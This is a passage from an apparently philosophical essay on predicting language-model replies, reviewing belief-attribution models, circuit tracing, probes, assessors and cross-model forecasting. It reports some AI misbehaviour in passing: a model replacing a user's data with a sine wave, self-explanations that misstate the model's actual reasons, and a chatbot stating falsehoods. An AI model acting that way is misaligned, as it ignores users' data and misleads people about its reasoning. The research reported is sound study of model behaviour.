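The researchers asked each language model for 16 outputs per case. For the kidney patient, three of the questions ask how likely the disease is: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One simply asks whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 describe the stakes in three different ways, at four levels each. At one level, for example, the model must decide:

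- whether to screen the patient, if it should do so whenever the chance of disease is at least 20%;
- whether to accept a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not;
- whether to screen the patient, if missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person.

Someone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three whenever the probability is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The thresholds for the other levels are 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

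Smolin and Wilder connect the belief to each decision with this formula:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

Here z is the language model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that this patient has the disease. The decision aⱼ is 1 if the language model answers yes to question j, and Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) is the probability of a yes given that belief. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is negative below 50% and positive above it. For each question j, the constants αⱼ and βⱼ together fix a tipping point, the belief at which the language model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and βⱼ sets how sharply its answers change there.

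Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tipping point is 10%. If βⱼ is 3, a language model with a belief of 20% answers yes about 92% of the time, and one with a belief of 5% answers yes about 10% of the time. If βⱼ is 1, the figures are 69% and 32%, so knowing the belief is much less useful for predicting the answer.

The formula requires βⱼ to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could in principle encode any pattern of answers, and there would be no reason to call it a belief. When the language model states a probability, Smolin and Wilder treat its answer as z plus random variation.

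They used about 80% of the cases to fit the constants and kept the rest for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the likelihood answers.

Smolin and Wilder mainly measure accuracy by concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly order two cases in which the language model gave different answers to the same question. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions for the most capable of the nine language models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Smolin and Wilder also compared the predictions' squared error with that of a forecaster who always predicts the average answer to each question. For capable models, attributing a belief removed about 60 to 90% of that forecaster's error. These predictions therefore clearly beat the base rate,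 which predictions can fail to do even when they are mostly right.

Less capable language models were much harder to predict. In the plotted examples, a stronger belief made them only slightly more likely to say yes, and their answers were noisy. The more capable models came closer to switching from no to yes at a definite threshold of belief strength.

### New kinds of question and new subjects

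In that test, the formula had already seen how the language model answered each kind of question in other cases. A person who takes the intentional stance claims to be able to do more, because they expect to predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation. Smolin and Wilder therefore tried a version of the formula in which the same two constants apply to all the questions that state the stakes:

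logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

The new term τⱼ is the threshold that the instructions imply, such as 20% for the four-to-one bet. This is close to Dennett's procedure, in that the prediction follows from a belief, z, and a goal that the user has set, τⱼ.

The researchers fitted this formula to two ways of describing the stakes and tested it on the third. They also fitted it to two domains and tested it on the other, then combined the two tests. For example, constants fitted only to decisions about patients and Werewolf players could be tested on decisions about scientific experiments. The predictions for the most capable models stayed very accurate. Their concordance was close to 1, and they removed roughly 60 to 80% of the squared error. The predictions for weaker models became significantly less accurate.

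Weaker models' decisions also depended on how a question described the stakes. These models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent screening decision. This difference had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted. The intentional stance may therefore predict newer assistants' responses better than studies of older ones suggest, at least for decisions like these.

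The forecaster needs only a few answers to infer the belief. For the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers. Adding a second hidden number to the formula, or allowing a more flexible link between belief and action, hardly changed the accuracy.

The belief isn't entirely stable, however. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in that reasoning. An answer given after different reasoning still helped an observer predict a model's decisions, but usually less than an answer given after the same reasoning. Someone who asks an assistant for its opinion in one conversation should therefore be less sure of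 what it will decide in another.

### How far this applies to everyday requests

Smolin and Wilder have shown that attributing a belief can give accurate forecasts, but not that people make such forecasts accurately. In their study, a computer estimated the constants from hundreds of cases and calculated each probability. A person would have to judge the strength of the belief and the effect of the stakes by intuition, and He and colleagues' participants were poor at predicting choices that involved risk.

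The method also works only for decisions that depend on a single yes-or-no unknown, and Smolin and Wilder leave other kinds of task for future work. A request to make an email sound less annoyed has no such unknown, and neither does most of the dinner request. A number between 0 and 1 might predict whether an assistant will warn the user that Parmesan isn't vegetarian, but it can't predict that the recipe will include quantities and steps.

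Even when the formula is applied to a new domain, it needs at least one earlier answer from the same language model about the same case. The person with one pan and a vegetarian flatmate usually has no such answer, and asking for the recipe would be quicker than getting one. They have to forecast from the request and what they already expect of assistants. None of these experiments had people read an ordinary request and predict which of its conditions the reply would meet, so the figures for gambles, trivia and kidney patients are only indirect evidence of how often people would be right.

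## What mechanistic accounts can forecast about ordinary requests

A user asking what to cook with one pan for a vegetarian flatmate can't see inside the assistant, so they have to forecast its reply from the request. A researcher with a copy of the model can inspect every weight, but the argument's third premise is that this doesn't help, because no mechanistic account yields forecasts of replies to such requests. The strong form of the premise is that these accounts forecast nothing about a reply. The weaker form is that they may forecast something, such as whether the reply will be correct, but nothing about its content.

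### Running the model

One objection to both forms is that the model's weights and the request together fix the probability of every possible next token, so a complete description of the model already exists and is never wrong.

Using a complete mechanistic description of an assistant to predict its reply means running the model. This takes as much work as asking the assistant and produces the reply itself, so it isn't a forecast.

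If a much smaller model usually replied much as a large one did, a forecaster could run it first and use its reply to predict the large model's. How far to trust the prediction would depend on how often the two models had agreed before. The smaller model would not explain how the large one works, and its own weights would be just as hard to interpret.

A partial run is more useful to researchers. When a model has just processed the last word of a request, it has produced much internal activity but none of its reply. A measurement at that point is not strictly a forecast, because the model has already started to run, but it seems fair to count it as one because it comes before the reply.

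Random sampling also makes replies harder to forecast. The weights give exact probabilities for the next token, but a forecaster wants to know, for example, the probability that a recipe will contain meat. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 300 tokens, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all those that contain meat. In practice, even a forecaster who has all the weights has to run the model many times and count. If half the recipes contain meat, 100 runs will estimate that share with a typical error of five percentage points.

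### Tracing how a model produced one token

A mechanistic account would be more useful if it were simpler than the model. The best-known attempt at a simpler account is circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, which describes the steps by which a model arrived at one token of its output.

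A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and the layers between them, which process the information at each token. The artificial neurons in those processing layers are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the processing layers, made of "features" that more often stand for a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. Their largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

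The substitute only roughly matches the original model. In a smaller research model, replacing the original layers with the best substitute left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model predicted easily, so the substitute should match more often on ordinary text. But even if it matched 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have only a 60% chance of matching ten tokens in a row.

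To study a prompt, the researchers first run the original model on it. They record where its attention layers moved information and how far the substitute's activity differed from the original's. They then add these records to the substitute as fixed quantities, which makes its output match the original's exactly. The corrected substitute is valid only for that prompt, which the original model has already run on.

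Researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affected each other and the chosen token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes the less important parts, typically cutting the number of features and other nodes tenfold while losing 20% of the explanation, but tens of thousands of connections often remain. Researchers work out what the features stand for by reading text that activates them, then group similar ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough for all their purposes.

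*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

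Experiments like this test forecasts of how a model will respond when its features are changed, because the researchers label and group the features before they measure the effect. To forecast how an unaltered model will answer a new question, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Chicago?", a researcher could assume that the model will go through the same steps. They would also have to know that Chicago is in Illinois and that the capital of Illinois is Springfield. Anyone who knows this and expects the assistant to know it too can forecast "Springfield" without a graph.

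Research on rhyming poems comes closer to forecasting content from a model's internal features. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. A researcher watching those features could have named two likely endings in advance. However, the researchers found them by tracing backwards from the finished line, and found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. A person who knows that the poem has to rhyme might also guess "rabbit" from the carrot, without seeing the features.

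Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 is the best case for a general account, because researchers can examine all 10,000 sums. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found that one set of features works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the total. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6" during 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. The same reasoning suggests that reversing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers also mislabelled several features at first, and they expect such mistakes to be more common outside arithmetic.

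Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph explains one output token, so a full account of the answer to an everyday request, such as a 300-token recipe, would take 300 graphs.

The method also doesn't explain why the attention layers moved information where they did. When the model correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features marking the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The dinner reply probably depends heavily on attention too, since the model has to connect each ingredient with what the user wrote about the flatmate.

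Circuit-tracing graphs have become easier to produce. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing them on popular models whose weights are public. Software might eventually do all the labelling and grouping too, but each graph would still describe a prompt that the model has already run on, so automation alone can't make circuit tracing a way to forecast replies.

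### Function vectors and instruction vectors

Other researchers look for internal activity that is shared by many requests and could in principle apply to a new one too. In Shanahan's "crick, crack, cruck" puzzle, for example, a model picks up the task from the prompt. Research on function vectors suggests that models represent such tasks internally.

According to Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), researchers calculate a function vector by first running the model on many prompts that demonstrate the same task. They then find the attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, that contribute most to success. They average each head's output over the prompts and add the averages together. Inserting the resulting list of numbers into the model's activity should make the model do the task.

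If researchers detected the vector for "give the opposite" while a model read a new prompt ending in "hot", they could forecast that the next word would be an opposite. They would need their own knowledge of English to forecast that the word would be "cold". For the dinner request, detecting a vector for "recommend one recipe" would add little to what the forecaster already knew from reading the request.

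Detecting function vectors would be more informative when a request is ambiguous. If researchers had vectors for "cut the calories" and "make the texture fluffier", they might be able to tell how the assistant had interpreted "Can you make this lighter?" before it replied. The forecaster would still reason about what a helpful cook would change. Friedman and Duede discuss a proposal by the philosopher Iwan Williams that function vectors have some of the characteristics of intentions. If he is right, mechanistic research might help people use the intentional stance more accurately by showing which goal to attribute to the assistant.

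Similar methods work for explicit instructions. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) reports that in Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, prompts with the same instruction produced more similar internal activity than prompts with different instructions. The researchers also calculated vectors for particular instructions by comparing the model's activity with and without them. Applying a vector made words related to its instruction more likely. The method was meant to make the model follow instructions better. For forecasting, detecting an instruction's vector adds little if the forecaster can already read the instruction.

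Comparing a model's internals before and after instruction tuning could explain why the tuned model answers a question instead of following it with more questions. But that explanation would apply equally to a request for dinner ideas and a request for a limerick, so it wouldn't help predict how the two replies will differ.

### Probes that predict whether a model will comply

Research on probes provides clearer counterexamples to the strong form of the third premise. Probes are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares them to a neuroscience technique that uses brain scans to infer what a person's brain is representing. Each point in a typical scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can record every artificial neuron in a language model exactly.

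One of the simplest probes uses the difference between two averages:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

To predict whether a model will follow an instruction, researchers build a probe from the model's internal activity. They collect many requests, check which ones the model complied with, and average the activity separately for the requests it followed and those it didn't. The probe measures how far a new request's activity lies along the direction from the second average to the first, and predicts compliance if it is past the midpoint between them.

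Suppose the activity consists of only two values, which average (4, 1) when the model complies and (2, 3) when it doesn't. Then θ is (2, −2). Multiplying each value of the midpoint, (3, 2), by the matching value of θ and adding the results gives 2. The same calculation gives 4 for a new request with activity (4, 2). This is more than 2, so the probe predicts compliance. Real models have thousands of values at each layer, but the calculation is still quick.

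Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) found a direction of this kind that predicts whether a reply will comply with an instruction (*Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*). This counts against the strong form of the premise, because it is a forecast about the reply from the model's internals. The direction also worked for tasks they hadn't used to find it, but they report that it did not generalise well to new types of instruction.

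This seriously limits the use of probes for everyday requests. A probe trained on instructions about length might not predict whether a model will follow "no list of options", and "We have one pan" isn't worded as an instruction at all. Researchers could train a probe for each kind of condition, but they would first need many replies that someone had checked for compliance. They could also use those replies to calculate how often the model usually complies, and the probe would be worth using only if it predicted compliance more accurately than that rate alone.

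Apple, where most of the team worked, reports that smaller models had success rates of about 30 to 40% on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, when this research began (Apple, 2025). If a model complies 35% of the time, always forecasting 35% gives a Brier score of about 0.23, which a good probe could reduce a lot. At 95% compliance, always forecasting 95% gives a score of about 0.05, so even a perfect probe could reduce it by only that much. Compliance probes will therefore add less to forecasts about easy requests as assistants get better at them.

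Later studies also read a model's activity before it replies. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that use this activity to predict whether the model will succeed. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and position just after the request, selected one, and tested it once on new data. They also tried predicting success from the prompt's word count alone. This baseline helps show whether a probe has learned more than that long questions tend to be hard.

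*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models represent the priority of different instructions, shows how much the baseline matters when judging a probe. Its best probe for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.97 at the last token of the prompt. Surface features of the prompts alone scored about 0.80, so the model's internal activity added only about 0.17. According to the paper, a probe's success is also unsurprising, because a model that produces two different outcomes must distinguish them somewhere internally.

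If a probe can forecast which of two conflicting instructions a reply will follow, it can forecast content, so the weaker form of the premise is false too. Suppose a recipe company instructs its assistant always to offer three dishes, but a user asks for only one. Someone who takes the intentional stance may not know which instruction the assistant will follow. A probe might predict this, though it couldn't predict which dishes the assistant would suggest.

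A defender of the premise could reply that a probe isn't a mechanistic account. It detects activity that correlates with an outcome without explaining how the model produces it, much as a barometer can help forecast rain without explaining what causes it. That activity may also correlate with something other than the outcome. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probes responded to the format of a task instead of the model's way of reasoning. Friedman and Duede describe an earlier truth probe, trained on affirmative statements, that failed on negative ones. Later probes seem to have overcome much of that problem, but the two philosophers think such tools are too fragile to answer questions about a model's mind without careful study of its behaviour.

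### Using a known mechanism to predict correctness

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied tasks for which researchers already had at least a partial account of the mechanism, and tested whether it could be used to predict when the model's answers would be right. The objection that probes aren't mechanistic therefore doesn't apply to their study.

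In one task, a model must say whether an item's price falls within a range, such as whether $7 is between $5 and $10. A model that solves this systematically should compare the price with each limit and answer yes if the price passes both tests. Researchers can find where a model stores the results of these comparisons by swapping internal activity between questions and watching how the answers change.

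Huang and colleagues then made the questions unfamiliar in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model made more mistakes on questions like these. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether an answer to an unfamiliar question came from the known mechanism:

1. Run the model on the new question and note its answer.
2. Copy the activity that should hold the result of the comparison.
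3. Insert it while the model processes a familiar question.
4. See how strongly the model now favours the answer it gave to the new question.
5. Repeat this with other familiar questions and average the results.

If the transplanted activity reliably produces the same answer, the model probably used its usual mechanism and the answer is probably right. If it doesn't, something other than the comparison probably influenced the answer.

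The tests covered five tasks, including questions about facts and multiple-choice exam questions. The measure was AUC-ROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On familiar questions, methods based on the mechanism did about as well as, or slightly better than, the model's own confidence (the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer). On unfamiliar questions, they did significantly better than earlier methods. Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods.

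Counterfactual simulation can't start until the model has answered, so it evaluates an existing answer rather than forecasting one. The second method, value probing, is closer to a forecast. It examines the stored result of the comparison and how clearly that result favors one side. The model computes this result before it answers, so a researcher could in principle read it first. Value probing is therefore a counterexample to the strong form of the premise, even for someone who doesn't accept ordinary probes as one.

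A forecast that a reply will be correct also predicts what it will say, if the forecaster knows the right answer. For example, if a model is asked whether a $7 item falls in the range of $5 to $10, and the method predicts a correct answer, the predicted reply is "yes". This works for questions with one right answer, and Huang and colleagues chose tasks in which the input determines the correct output. But "Tell me what to cook" has thousands of acceptable answers, and nobody has a verified account of how a model chooses among them.

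The method also takes a lot of preparation. Researchers need a correct description of how the model solves the task, the location of each step inside that model, and a set of questions with checked answers. Counterfactual simulation then runs the model several more times for each new question. All of this requires access to the weights, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep private, so ordinary users couldn't apply any of these methods unless the company built them into the product.

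### Showing internal measurements to users

For *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a website where users write a system prompt, the standing instructions that give a chatbot its character. Before chatting, users can see a round chart of how empathetic, formal, toxic or sycophantic (inclined to flatter) the chatbot is likely to be. The chart is based on the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model.

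The researchers measured eight pairs of opposite traits, such as funny and serious. For each pair, they had another language model, Claude Haiku, write five system prompts that called for the trait and five that called for its opposite. One prompt asked for compassion, for example, and its counterpart for detachment. Llama responded to 40 situations under each prompt, including one in which a friend has just lost their job. GPT-4.1-mini rated the responses, and the researchers discarded those that didn't show the intended trait. They then subtracted the average activity for one trait from the average for its opposite, as in the simplest probes. The result, b, is a direction for the trait. A new system prompt's score is:

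s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a is the model's internal activity at the last token of the system prompt, and s measures how far a points in the direction of the trait. The website rescales the scores so that users can compare traits.

To test the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write 25 new system prompts per pair of traits, asking for the trait at five different levels. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores (R²) for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity. It accounted for 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The researchers also used this test to choose which layer of the model to read, so the results may be better than they would be on fresh prompts.

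The test shows that the scores reflect the instructions in a system prompt, but not that the chatbot follows them. A person could also read "be extremely formal" and forecast a formal chatbot, and the test didn't compare the scores with human forecasts. Shorter prompts also tended to produce more extreme scores than longer ones with equivalent content.

In an experiment with the website, 80 people each designed a chatbot to give emotional support and predicted its traits before chatting with it for up to ten minutes. Their predictions correlated positively with the internal scores for all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, but for 11 of those traits the average prediction differed significantly from the average score. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less serious and less sycophantic.

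Karny and colleagues conclude that users can't reliably anticipate a chatbot's behaviour. But they used the internal scores as the true values, so some of the apparent errors in users' predictions may be errors in the scores. The average differences also depend on how they converted two different scales to a common one, and they acknowledge that the conversion may have made users' predictions seem too extreme.

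The chart didn't clearly help people anticipate behaviour either. The 42 people who could see it rated it very helpful, and their trust in the chatbot afterwards averaged 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those without it. But they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and they didn't revise their prompts more often. The experiment couldn't test whether the chart made predictions more accurate, because everyone predicted the traits before the chart appeared.

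One participant had asked for truth and honesty, and noticed that the chart showed both as low priorities. The chatbot then said something false. The internal measurement may have correctly forecast a fault that the user's instructions gave no reason to expect, but this is only one anecdote. The website saved every conversation, so the researchers could have had people rate the chatbots' replies for each trait, then checked whether the scores or the users' predictions were closer to those ratings.

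## Forecasts from test records and from other language models

The intentional stance might not be the best way to predict the recipe for the vegetarian flatmate, even if no mechanistic account could predict it. A forecaster can look up how the assistant answered similar requests, or ask another language model what it will do, without considering the assistant's workings or its supposed beliefs. If either method predicts everyday replies better than the intentional stance, step 4 of the argument is false.

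### Base rates

The simplest record is a count. Someone who has asked an assistant for 50 recipes and received numbered steps in 48 can estimate a 96% chance that the next recipe will have them. Regular users make rough content forecasts like this from memory.

A base rate gives the same forecast for every request of its type. Suppose 40% of an assistant's recipes contain meat. That figure is badly wrong for the flatmate's vegetarian dinner, so the forecaster needs a separate count for vegetarian requests, and perhaps another for vegetarian requests with one pan and no coriander. Each narrower type has fewer past replies to count, and a truly new request has none.

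Base rates for correctness have the same weakness. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from an American maths competition. A forecaster who knows only that figure has to give every problem, easy or hard, the same chance of success. This forecaster's AUC-ROC score is exactly 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

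### Learning from a model's successes and failures

*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) defines an assessor as an external system that predicts another system's scores. An assessor can predict different scores for requests of the same type. Developers can use one to send each request to the model most likely to handle it well, or to reject requests that a model would probably handle badly.

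To build an assessor, researchers give a model thousands of questions, mark its answers, and train a second program to predict the marks from the questions alone. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this for 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Their method, ADeLe, gives each question a demand profile, which records how much of each ability the question requires.

The profile has 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

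One of their examples is a logic puzzle about five groups. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, nothing is both a C and a D, and every D is an E. The question is what follows about A and E. (Nothing does.) The method would handle it like this:

1. GPT-4o reads the written guide to each scale and rates the question. It might give 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for working out what people think.
2. The researchers measure the logical ability of the model they want to predict. They take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the logical one, and plot the model's success rate at each level of logical demand. The model's ability is the level at which a curve fitted to these points crosses 50%.
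3. They compare the two. If the model's logical ability is 3 (an invented figure), it has less than an even chance on a question that demands 4, however much it knows about chemistry.
4. For a more exact forecast, they train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees, on the model's past results. It turns all 19 numbers into a probability of success.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared this assessor with two that work from the question's wording. One was a small Llama model that they trained further for the purpose, and the other was a random forest that used word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. These are the average AUC-ROC scores, with more weight given to the stronger models:

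| Questions in the test | Demand profile | Further-trained Llama | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Demand profiles help most when the questions are unfamiliar. The probabilities predicted from them had an average error of only about four percentage points on the new benchmarks. Training the random forest took four seconds on an ordinary processor once GPT-4o had rated the questions, while training the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

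But for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is partly because the collection has too few very hard questions. o1 already answered 84% of the collection's questions correctly, so today's models would probably give an assessor even fewer failures to learn from. An earlier study, *100 instances is all you need* (2024), also found that assessors generally did worse on unfamiliar data, and suggested that randomness in the models' replies may limit how predictable they are.

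These assessors predict only whether an answer will be correct. If an assessor predicts success on the question about A and E, a forecaster who knows some logic can expect the reply to be "nothing", but if it predicts failure, the forecaster still doesn't know which wrong conclusion the model will draw. The dinner request would presumably get low ratings on most scales, so the assessor would predict a good reply, which the user already expected.

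Developers could instead train an assessor to forecast what a reply will contain, by marking whether past replies met a particular condition. They would need many marked replies for each kind of condition. A company that runs an assistant has the conversations to do this, but an individual user does not.

### One language model predicting another

A language model can forecast another model's reply without any special training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts in *Would this change your answer?*, mostly on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They sampled 30 replies to each request and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour, then edit the request in various ways to find the cause.

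In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

The forecaster was a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation and a description of one edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers could check this content forecast because they had already run the edited request.

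Opus could also use three tools for reading the other model's internal activity, but none improved its forecasts. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the tools changed the AUC-ROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the forecaster. The tools could read activity but not alter it, because altering it would have come close to running the experiment. The result fits the premise that mechanistic accounts add little to forecasts of content, but it also shows that a language model can compete with human forecasters using only the text.

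Some behaviours are hard to predict from the intentional stance. When a user asked one model to convert code to MATLAB, a programming language, it replaced the user's data with a sine wave. A cooperative programmer would have kept the data. But the model also plotted sine waves for other MATLAB requests, and never did so for R or JavaScript, so a record of its responses to those requests would have predicted the sine wave here.

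Surprises like this may be fairly common. In the test of Gemma, 4,714 requests led to 1,408 investigations of unexpected behaviour, about three for every ten requests. This ratio doesn't measure how often the intentional stance fails, because the unexpected behaviour could be a small detail and had to occur in only 30% of the replies. The researchers also removed very short requests, which tend to get generic replies.

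### A model predicting itself

Asking the assistant itself what it would say might work better. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Looking Inward*, with models that are now old. They asked each model about a feature of the reply it would give to an imagined prompt. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second letter of its reply.

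Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always given the most common answer for that type of question. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on new sets of prompts. When Llama 70B and GPT-4o were both trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Binder and colleagues concluded that each model had some access to facts about itself that another model could not learn from its behaviour.

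Later work disputes this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection from other researchers, who found that models are better at predicting any model similar to them, and have no advantage in predicting themselves beyond that similarity. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own replies and each other's. Neither model predicted the effects on its own replies better than the other model did when trained on the same data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

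The length of replies to everyday requests is a bigger problem for prediction, since a recipe is much more like a film review than a single word. Even after training, Binder and colleagues' models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the length of their reply, the main character in a story they would write, or whether their film review would be favourable.

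### Using a model's explanations

A model's explanation of one answer can help another model predict its answer to a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. In one set, a model read a patient's profile, said whether the patient had heart disease, and explained why. Five other language models then predicted, with and without the explanation, what the first model would say about a second patient whose profile differed in one or two details.

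Without explanations, the predictions were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model they were about. With explanations, they were right 70% to 82% of the time. To compare models that were not equally predictable to begin with, Mayne and colleagues calculated the share of errors that explanations removed:

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% without explanations to 81.4% with them, so explanations removed about 36% of the errors. Across the 18 models, they removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. The volunteers in Hong and Roth's study improved less, by two percentage points, but the questions were different.

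Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five forecasters. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight into four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Asking for better explanations may not solve this, since *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that prompting can make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

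Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The forecasters still got around nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model gave it.

All these answers were choices between two options, and Mayne and colleagues say extending the method to free text remains an open problem. The forecaster also needs an earlier answer to a very similar question, which the person asking about dinner doesn't have.

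### What each method needs

| Method | What it forecasts | What it needs | Could an ordinary user apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Content or correctness | Past replies to the same type of request | Yes, roughly, from memory |
| Assessor, with or without demand profiles | Correctness, or content if someone marks past replies for it | Usually thousands of marked replies | Only if a company provides it |
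| Another language model | Content or correctness | The request, and ideally some past replies | Yes, by asking a second assistant |
| The model itself | Simple features of short replies | Training on its own behaviour | No, because untrained models do badly |
| Another model with an explanation | So far, choices between two answers | An answer to a similar question and the reasons for it | Yes, but it takes several steps |

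Asking a second assistant to predict the first one's recipe takes about as long as asking the first one for it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to a model could run it instead of forecasting. Forecasts are more useful to a company that has to choose a model before sending it a million requests. The intentional stance takes the user almost no effort, so even a more accurate method may not be worth using for a single dinner.

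### Is the forecasting model taking the intentional stance?

Suppose a user asks a second assistant to predict the first assistant's reply, and it correctly predicts a meatless dish without coriander. It may have used the intentional stance, predicting what a helpful agent would do with the information in the request. It may have generated its own answer to the request and used that as its prediction. Or it may have learned from its training text that replies to such requests usually leave out meat.

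Binder and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that their models predicted themselves by computing the reply internally and then reading off the feature in question. This would fit the finding that models predict similar models better, and it resembles the cruder kind of simulation in which people ask "what would I say?" without adjusting for differences. Mayne and colleagues' result fits the intentional stance better, because a forecaster who thinks in terms of reasons should benefit from any good reason for an answer. But a program that has learned which reasons usually go with which answers would benefit too.

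Dennett thought a record of someone's responses could support a "species of design stance", and ADeLe's random forest is closer to that than to the intentional stance. It relies on patterns in past marks, not on what the user wants. Its scales come from human psychology, a tradition that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trace back to everyday words for people, such as "smart", but the scales measure abilities rather than beliefs or desires.

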